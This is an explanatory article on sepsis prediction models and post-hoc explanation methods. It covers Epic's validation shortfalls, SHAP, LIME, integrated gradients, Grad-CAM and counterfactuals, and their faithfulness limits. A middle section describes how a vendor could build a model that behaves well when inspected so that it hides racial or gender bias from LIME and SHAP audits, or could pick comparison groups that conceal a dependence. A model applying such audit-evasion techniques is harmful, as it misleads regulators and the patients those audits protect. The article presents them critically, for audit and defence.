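Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of these, about 7%, involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. The hospital's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. At that threshold, the results work out as follows:

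| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it. The model added little to what clinicians already noticed. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

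Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to the figures Epic reported.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. It tended to do worse at hospitals where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more other illnesses. A vendor that gave all nine hospitals a single accuracy figure, even a correct one, would have misled some of them.

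### Why the vendor's figure was higher

Much of the gap probably comes from when the model made its predictions. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, because a warning is most useful then. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. After onset, a patient's vital signs and treatment often make the diagnosis much easier.

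Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, pointed to a related problem in how Epic had defined sepsis. In his view, the company had built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with more recent records from the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect a serious infection.

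In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. A hospital cannot use the original version's figures to judge how well the new one works there.

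A tool with low accuracy can still be useful. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis warnings in the emergency department of a hospital in Cleveland, Ohio. For some patients, the warnings went to doctors and to a pharmacist who could help get antibiotics started. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks. The trial tested the warnings together with the pharmacist's help, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

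### Which disclosures would have revealed the shortfall

A complete set of source attributes might not have exposed the problem, because the accuracy entry would have repeated the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic already gave its customers. The entry on external validation would have been the most useful. If Epic had written there that no information was available, a careful hospital committee would have known that Epic was offering no independent check of the figure. It could then have tested the model on the hospital's own records, as Michigan did.

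The 31 did not clearly include other useful facts. To see why 0.83 was misleading, a hospital needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis, how long before onset each prediction came, and that antibiotic orders were an input. The rule required a description of the output and measures of its validity, but a vendor could have provided both without mentioning any of these facts. The inputs that the rule listed for disclosure were mostly demographic and social data.

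An explanation for each patient would have supplied some of the missing information. For a logistic regression, a vendor can calculate exactly how much each input adds to a score, so the explanation could have been simple and faithful. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" among the main reasons would have realised that the alert partly reflected a colleague's suspicion. If her hospital had collected these explanations for a few weeks, it might have noticed that the alerts often reflected what its own doctors already suspected.

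The explanations would have helped much less in finding how often the model was wrong. In 1,709 of the stays with sepsis, the score never reached the threshold, so staff would have had no alert to explain. In flagged patients, a fast pulse and low blood pressure could be the true reasons for the score whether or not the patient had sepsis. Hospitals would have to follow up both flagged and unflagged patients to calculate that the model missed 67% of cases and that 88% of its flags were wrong.

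### Purchase contracts in place of the rule

Hospitals can still ask for what ONC no longer requires. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring the vendor to provide them again with every update to the model. The Epic case suggests some additions:

- the exact definition of the condition that the model predicts
- a full list of inputs, marking those that depend on clinicians' own decisions
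- accuracy measured only on predictions that come early enough to be useful
- a trial period in which the software scores the hospital's patients without showing staff the results
- notice before an update, and access to the scores that the hospital needs for its own monitoring

The trial period is probably the most valuable, because it does not depend on the vendor's honesty or on how similar the vendor's test patients were to the hospital's own, but it requires staff who can run the analysis. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports results from a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record software. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested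 them for bias.

A hospital that relies on a contract for information about an AI tool also needs the bargaining power to get it. A large university hospital can threaten to buy its sepsis tool elsewhere. A small rural hospital that depends on one company for its entire record system may have to accept the standard contract, and is also less likely to have anyone who can test the model. Under HTI-1, both hospitals got the same information without having to negotiate for it.

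Vendors may keep some of the model cards anyway. When ONC proposed dropping a different requirement, on lists of patients' implants, it argued that developers were unlikely to remove a feature their customers used, since this would be expensive and against the customers' interests. The same could be true of the screens that display source attributes. But someone at the vendor has to collect new facts for those screens each time a model is added or updated. From 28 December, a vendor can omit them without risking its certification, though a customer's contract may still require them.

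## How post-hoc explanation methods work

Developers mostly use a few methods published in 2016 and 2017 to explain why a black-box model flagged a particular patient. Of these, healthcare research most often uses SHAP (especially for tables of patient data), Grad-CAM (for medical images) and LIME, according to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of AI explanations with cardiovascular staff. The study attributes this to their popularity rather than any systematic comparison. Integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations are less common.

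These methods measure different things, so they can produce different numbers for the same patient even when each is calculated correctly.

### An invented sepsis score

Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from three yes-or-no findings. Every patient starts at 5%. Fever adds 10 percentage points, low blood pressure adds 15, and raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen) adds 10. Low blood pressure and raised lactate together add another 20. If each finding counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the formula is:

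risk = 5 + 10 × fever + 15 × pressure + 10 × lactate + 20 × pressure × lactate

Only eight kinds of patient are possible:

| Findings | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Fever | 15% |
| Low blood pressure | 20% |
| Raised lactate | 15% |
| Fever and low blood pressure | 30% |
| Fever and raised lactate | 25% |
| Low blood pressure and raised lactate | 50% |
| All three | 60% |

The software alerts staff when the risk reaches 40%, so it flags a patient with all three findings. A formula this short needs no post-hoc explanation, but it lets a reader check each method's output against what the model does.

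### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to work for cases similar to the patient's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model at all, since the software only has to feed in cases and read off the outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Make variants of the patient's record by switching some of her findings off.
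2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the patient.
4. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, using only a few inputs.

The fitting step looks for the linear formula g that makes this sum as small as possible, where f is the model and z is a variant:

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

For the patient with all three findings, the variants are the eight rows of the table. Suppose her own record has a weight of 1 and each finding that is switched off cuts the weight to a quarter. The best fit is then:

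risk ≈ −7.8 + 10 × fever + 31 × pressure + 26 × lactate

A doctor would see three bars, the longest for low blood pressure. The formula puts this patient's risk at 59.2%, close to the model's 60%. For a patient with no findings, it gives an impossible −7.8%, so the doctor should not apply it to patients very different from this one.

The bars also depend on how quickly the weights fall. If all eight variants are weighted equally, low blood pressure gets 25 and lactate 20. If variants with several findings switched off get almost no weight, the numbers approach 35 and 30. A real model has too many inputs for the software to try every variant, so it samples them at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

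A reader can conclude from LIME's output that the model's score rises with these findings for patients much like this one, and roughly by how much. An input missing from the list may still have affected the score. If the software showed only the two longest bars, for example, it would leave out fever, which adds 10 points. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not represent the model accurately if the model behaves irregularly even for very similar patients. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

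Even a rough explanation can expose a flaw in a model that its accuracy alone would not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. One of its most important words was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

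### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to build SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the patient's score and a reference score.

Take a patient with no findings as the reference. To get from her 5% to the flagged patient's 60%, add the findings one at a time and record how much the risk rises at each step. The order matters, because low blood pressure adds 15 points if it comes before raised lactate and 35 if it comes after. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

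| Order | Fever | Low blood pressure | Raised lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, pressure, lactate | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Fever, lactate, pressure | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Pressure, fever, lactate | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Pressure, lactate, fever | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Lactate, fever, pressure | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Lactate, pressure, fever | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| **Average** | **10** | **25** | **20** |

The three averages add up to 55, which is exactly the difference between 5% and 60%. The general formula for input i, in a model with n inputs, gives the same result:

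φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

S is a group of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For low blood pressure, the sum is 15/3 + 15/6 + 35/6 + 35/3 = 25.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only this one has three properties:

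- The numbers add up exactly to the model's output.
- An input that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

LIME with its usual weights can break the first rule, as the 59.2% figure did. Lundberg and Lee also worked out the weights that make LIME's fitting step produce Shapley values.

If her blood pressure were normal, the risk would fall by 35 points, to the 25% that the table gives for fever and raised lactate. "Low blood pressure: 25" could easily be misread as meaning that it would fall by only 25. The Shapley value is smaller because it splits the 20 points for the combination equally between the two findings, whereas removing either one takes away all 20. The two numbers would agree in an additive model, where each input contributes the same points whatever the others are.

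A Shapley value is an input's fair share of the credit for a prediction, under stated rules. It doesn't predict what happens when that input changes, and assuming it does could affect a decision. A doctor who subtracted lactate's 20 points from a 60% risk would expect a risk of 40% and a continuing alert, but the model would give 30% and no alert.

### The comparison case

The numbers also depend on whom the software compares the patient with. Suppose the comparison patient already has raised lactate, and so a risk of 15%. There are now only 45 points to explain. Fever still gets 10, but low blood pressure gets 35, because it always arrives when lactate is already raised. Lactate gets 0, because the two patients don't differ in it. Software can also compare the patient with a whole group and average the results:

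| Comparison | Starting risk | Fever | Low blood pressure | Raised lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with no findings | 5 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Patient with raised lactate | 15 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Group with equal numbers of both | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 60 and correctly accounts for the same score. A contribution of 0 for lactate means only that lactate doesn't distinguish this patient from the comparison patient. Her risk would still fall by 30 points if her lactate were normal.

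US lenders face the same choice when they pick reasons for refusing a loan, and the subtraction they use is a special case of SHAP. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the person's value minus the average value. With the sign reversed, this is how far the applicant's score for that input falls below the average for all applicants, which is the shortfall the lender calculates.

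Most models can't run when an input such as blood pressure is missing. SHAP's definition handles this by averaging the model's predictions over the values the missing input would likely take, given the known inputs. That average is hard to compute, so software often assumes that the inputs are independent and substitutes values from other patients. It may then combine one patient's upper blood pressure reading with another's lower reading, creating an impossible patient whose lower reading is the higher of the two, and include the model's prediction for that patient in the average.

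### SHAP in a sepsis product

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, uses SHAP to explain its scores. In April 2024 it became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis to receive FDA authorisation. Doctors order it like a lab test for patients with a suspected infection. The model is a random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, and it uses up to 22 inputs. Because 22 inputs have more than four million combinations, the software estimates each SHAP value from 100 rounds of random sampling, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024).

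SHAP values start from the average score in the training data. That data came from 2,366 patients for whom doctors had ordered a blood culture, and Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that 32% of them had sepsis. A positive SHAP value therefore means that a measurement raised the score relative to the average for patients whose doctors were already worried about them, not for the general public.

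An example screen in the summary shows how this could confuse a reader. For a patient with a score of 92 out of 100, the screen lists a respiratory rate of 63 and an upper blood pressure reading of 77, among other factors, under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis". It lists a white blood cell count of 11.5 under "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis", although that count is slightly above the usual range and doctors learn to treat a high count as a sign of infection. It may be listed there because 11.5 is unremarkable among people with suspected infections.

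The summary warns that the relationship between inputs and score may be complex, and that clinically abnormal values may contribute little. It also warns that the score is not a probability, so a patient who scores 20 does not have a 20% chance of sepsis. A SHAP value of 10 on this scale would therefore not mean 10 percentage points of risk, unlike in the invented example. The authorisation order (FDA, 2024) required the maker to present the outputs with the information needed to interpret them, but did not specifically require feature attributions.

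### Integrated gradients

An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, too many to switch off in every combination. For neural networks, developers can use gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly, and software can compute the gradients for every pixel in one pass.

Gradients alone can be misleading. Imagine a model in which risk rises with lactate up to a level of 4 and then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slight change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though lactate raised her risk. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this with integrated gradients. The software starts from a baseline image, usually a completely black one, turns it into the real image in small equal steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

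attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient of pixel i between b and x

Here x is the real image and b is the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of that difference, and they recommend that developers check how close the total is.

The invented score can illustrate the calculation if each finding varies smoothly from 0 to 1. As all three findings increase together, the gradient for blood pressure rises from 15 to 35, so blood pressure gets the average, 25. Fever gets 10 and lactate 20, the same as their Shapley values.

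The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain rules, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes these counterexamples and proves four new versions of the claim. These proofs show that a method follows a set of rules, but a radiologist may still want to know something the rules don't cover.

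Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. They were positive around the lesions' edges and negative inside, which suggested that the network focused on the boundaries. A specialist could reasonably conclude that those pixels affected the grade, but she could not learn how the network combined them. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

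The baseline matters here too. A pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline gets zero attribution, because the difference between them is zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung can leave a dark area where lung tissue should be. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels in that area would get little or no attribution even if the network depended on them. A baseline of random noise would produce a different map.

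### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for small patterns and combine these into larger ones. The last scanning layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid shows where in the image a particular pattern appears. For a possible diagnosis such as pneumonia, the software then:

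1. calculates how much the pneumonia score would change with each cell of each grid
2. averages these gradients within each grid, which gives the grid a single weight
3. multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together
4. sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray

In symbols, where Aₖ is a grid and αₖ its weight:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids had only 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the colours look smooth on the screen because the software stretches the grid to fit the image.

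The map shows roughly where the patterns that raised the score were. Each diagnosis has its own map, so a doctor can compare them. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlighted only the cat. But Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Similarly, a bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network had detected pneumonia there, or a drainage tube in the same place. The final step also removes evidence against the diagnosis, so a doctor can't tell from the map whether there was any.

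Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method in recent reviews of imaging research, though many of the studies reviewed use no explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies described at least one explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used any.

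### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations don't divide the score among the inputs. For the patient with all three findings, the software can simply try each single change and see whether the alert disappears:

| Change | New risk | Alert at 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 50% | Yes |
| Normal blood pressure | 25% | No |
| Normal lactate | 30% | No |

Either of two changes would cancel the alert on its own. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again, which makes a counterfactual much easier to verify than an attribution.

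Real inputs have many possible values, so the software has to search for a small change that is enough. The method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It looks for an altered record x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first part penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes to the patient's record x. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

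The explanation a doctor sees can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a patient's upper blood pressure reading is 84, where anything below 90 counts as low, and her lactate is 3.5, where anything above 2 counts as raised. In raw units, the lactate change of 1.5 is smaller than the blood pressure change of 6. But if blood pressure typically varies by 12 and lactate by 0.5, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 0.5 for blood pressure and 3 for lactate, so blood pressure is the closer change. Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one alone.

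Counterfactuals are useful for contesting a decision. If the raised lactate result belonged to another patient, the table shows that the mix-up triggered the alert. For the same reason, counterfactuals can provide the kind of answer the Court of Justice of the EU suggested for CK's credit profile.

A single counterfactual reveals only some of what the model depends on. A doctor who reads "with normal blood pressure, there would have been no alert" can't conclude that lactate was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For Black students, the counterfactuals included a change of race, which showed that race affected their predictions. For white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score, although the same network made both sets of predictions. A rejected applicant could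 therefore receive a correct counterfactual that doesn't reveal discrimination in the model.

### What the numbers can't show about disease

All of these methods describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, and none shows what made the patient ill. Suppose the invented score had flagged the woman in Nevada with all three findings. Once dopamine had brought her blood pressure back to normal, the score would have fallen by 35 points and the alert would have stopped, but the dopamine would not have cured any infection she had.

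An input can also result from the illness, or from what the staff already suspect, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model. An attribution method could correctly assign those orders a large share of a patient's score, but that would not mean that antibiotics caused her sepsis.

The mistake is harder to spot when the conclusion sounds medically reasonable. In *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of patients with appendicitis, a SHAP plot showed lower predicted risk for patients with better immune and nutritional status, which the study described as "a substantial protective effect". The plot shows only that the model gave these patients lower scores. They may have been healthier in other ways, and a trial would be the best way to find out whether improving their nutrition prevents septic shock. *Clinical and Behavioral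 Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful, and treats its SHAP rankings as specific to the model and useful for generating hypotheses.

Some technical terms make the confusion more likely. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, note that the product's developers used "interventional" SHAP values. The term refers to changing numbers in the model's input, not to doing anything to a patient.

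Counterfactuals can be misread in the same way, because they sound like advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk, and one woman's explanation was that she would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The calculation holds her other seven inputs fixed, including her body mass index and blood sugar, but a treatment that changed her insulin level could change those too. They left such links out deliberately, because accurate causal models are difficult to build and a patient checking her record for errors doesn't need one, though they accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need one.

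## How closely post-hoc explanations match the model

A correctly calculated attribution can still give a doctor the wrong idea of what the model does. Researchers can't directly check an explanation against how a network reached its output, so they use indirect tests. They damage a model and check whether the explanation changes, build models whose workings they already know, compare explanation methods with each other, or work out mathematically what a reader could infer from an explanation.

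### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps in two ways. In one test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network. It memorised the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's heat map looked the same as it did for a network trained on the real diagnoses, the map did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

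Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps to get a sharper picture, also failed, so a vendor that sharpens its Grad-CAM maps this way could be replacing a method that passed with one that failed.

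When the network's top layers were randomized, the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients no longer matched the original ones, but the bright areas stayed in similar places. In the map of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the outlines of the image show through regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any model. A radiologist judging such a map by eye could easily accept it.

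Passing the weight randomization test is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. A map that highlighted exactly the pixels the network ignored would pass too. Failing is also less conclusive than it looked in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to the original study, showed that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image model and found that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were random.

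### A model that behaves well when inspected

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by feeding it altered records, many of which don't look like real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this weakness to hide discrimination. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased model and has to let customers and regulators query it, but doesn't have to show them its code. The company trains a detector to tell real records from altered ones, and combines two models:

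e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if it does not

Here f is the biased model, ψ is a harmless one, and e is what the regulator can query. Real applicants get decisions from f, while the explanation software mostly receives outputs from ψ.

Slack and colleagues built biased models that used one sensitive input and nothing else. For 6,172 defendants in Florida, the model labelled people high risk if they were African American and low risk otherwise. The table shows how often the attack replaced the sensitive input with a harmless one as the most important feature:

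| Data | Sensitive input | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless model used two inputs instead of one. The attack then succeeded for 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. SHAP's contributions have to add up to the score, so SHAP tends to spread the credit over several inputs, including race.

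The attack depends on a reasonably accurate detector, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed some real decisions, since the disguised model agreed with the biased one in only 75% to 91% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. An auditor could also ignore the explanations and compare decisions for real applicants of different races, which the company can't disguise without giving up the bias.

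A vendor that supplies its own explanations doesn't need a detector, because it can choose the comparison group. In the invented sepsis score, lactate's contribution fell from 20 points to 0 when the comparison patient also had raised lactate. A vendor whose model relied on antibiotic orders could likewise compare every flagged patient with people who already had such an order. "Antibiotics ordered" would then get a contribution of zero, and every number on the screen would be correct. A hospital that sees only the screen can't notice this. It would need to know the comparison group, and preferably be able to choose another.

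### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists who run more than one method often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them, all at US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement. They rarely minded if two methods produced different numbers, but they expected the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures, of which the simplest is:

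feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

For the invented patient with fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate, LIME ranked blood pressure and lactate highest. SHAP, using the comparison patient who had raised lactate, ranked blood pressure and fever highest. The two lists share one input, blood pressure, so their agreement for k = 2 is 1/2.

The researchers then compared six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. For a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large regions mattered, with a rank correlation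 of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with another method that multiplies gradients by the input's value. The disagreement was between these two pairs. If a patient's lactate is so high that the predicted risk has levelled off, the plain gradient for lactate can correctly be zero while integrated gradients correctly gives lactate a large share. But a doctor who reads "most important factors" on a screen doesn't know which measure the software used.

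The way people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing the more intuitive explanation selects for plausibility and would tend to hide the cases in which the model does something odd.

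The study is also often quoted for its finding that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure is based on only 14 people who had encountered the problem at work. Seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different post-hoc explanation methods agree about them. A hospital would then not have to account for conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

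### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose a doctor sees that lactate contributed 30 points to a patient's risk, and concludes that the score would go up if her lactate rose further. Here are two models that use only lactate:

| Lactate | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (comparison patient) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 60% |
| 3 (this patient) | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% |

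SHAP and integrated gradients both give lactate 30 percentage points in both models, because the risk is 50% for this patient and 20% for the comparison patient. The doctor therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether she has model A, in which more lactate means a higher risk, or model B, in which it means a lower one.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general, in a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

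- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score of the baseline, or Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where Φⱼ is the attribution of input j and X is drawn from the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. LIME is outside the theorem.

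The proof assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the doctor is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the patient and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

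Now let someone use the attribution, by any rule she likes, to decide between two possible behaviours near the patient, such as "risk rises with lactate" and "risk falls with lactate". Call her sensitivity the chance that she recognises a falling risk, and her specificity the chance that she recognises a rising one, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

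Flipping a coin without looking at the model gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that recognises a falling risk at least 80% of the time must be wrong at least 80% of the time for some model with a rising risk. The proof works like the table above. Bilodeau and colleagues take any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, and construct a model that has both by adjusting what it does far from her.

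This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most models, and a trained network may be much less extreme than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

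They give the example of a 2021 study of cancer trials, which used Shapley values to examine which eligibility criteria affected the results. The study took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem means that a value near zero doesn't guarantee this, though it doesn't show that those criteria did have an effect. Anyone planning to relax a criterion should rerun the analysis without it.

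### Credit for an input that made no difference

Shapley values can also give credit to an input that played no part in a patient's score. Consider a model with two yes-or-no inputs, adapted from an example by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 10 | 50 |
| On dialysis | 40 | 40 |

A patient on dialysis with a fever scores 40. The model ignores fever in dialysis patients, so dialysis alone guarantees her score.

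SHAP compares her score of 40 with the average for all four kinds of patient, which is 35 if they are equally common, and divides the 5-point difference between dialysis and fever. Dialysis raises the expected score from 35 to 40 if SHAP adds it first, but lowers it from 45 to 40 if SHAP adds it after fever. SHAP averages the two orders, so dialysis gets zero. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets all 5. The doctor would read that fever raised her patient's score and that dialysis was irrelevant, when the opposite is closer to the truth.

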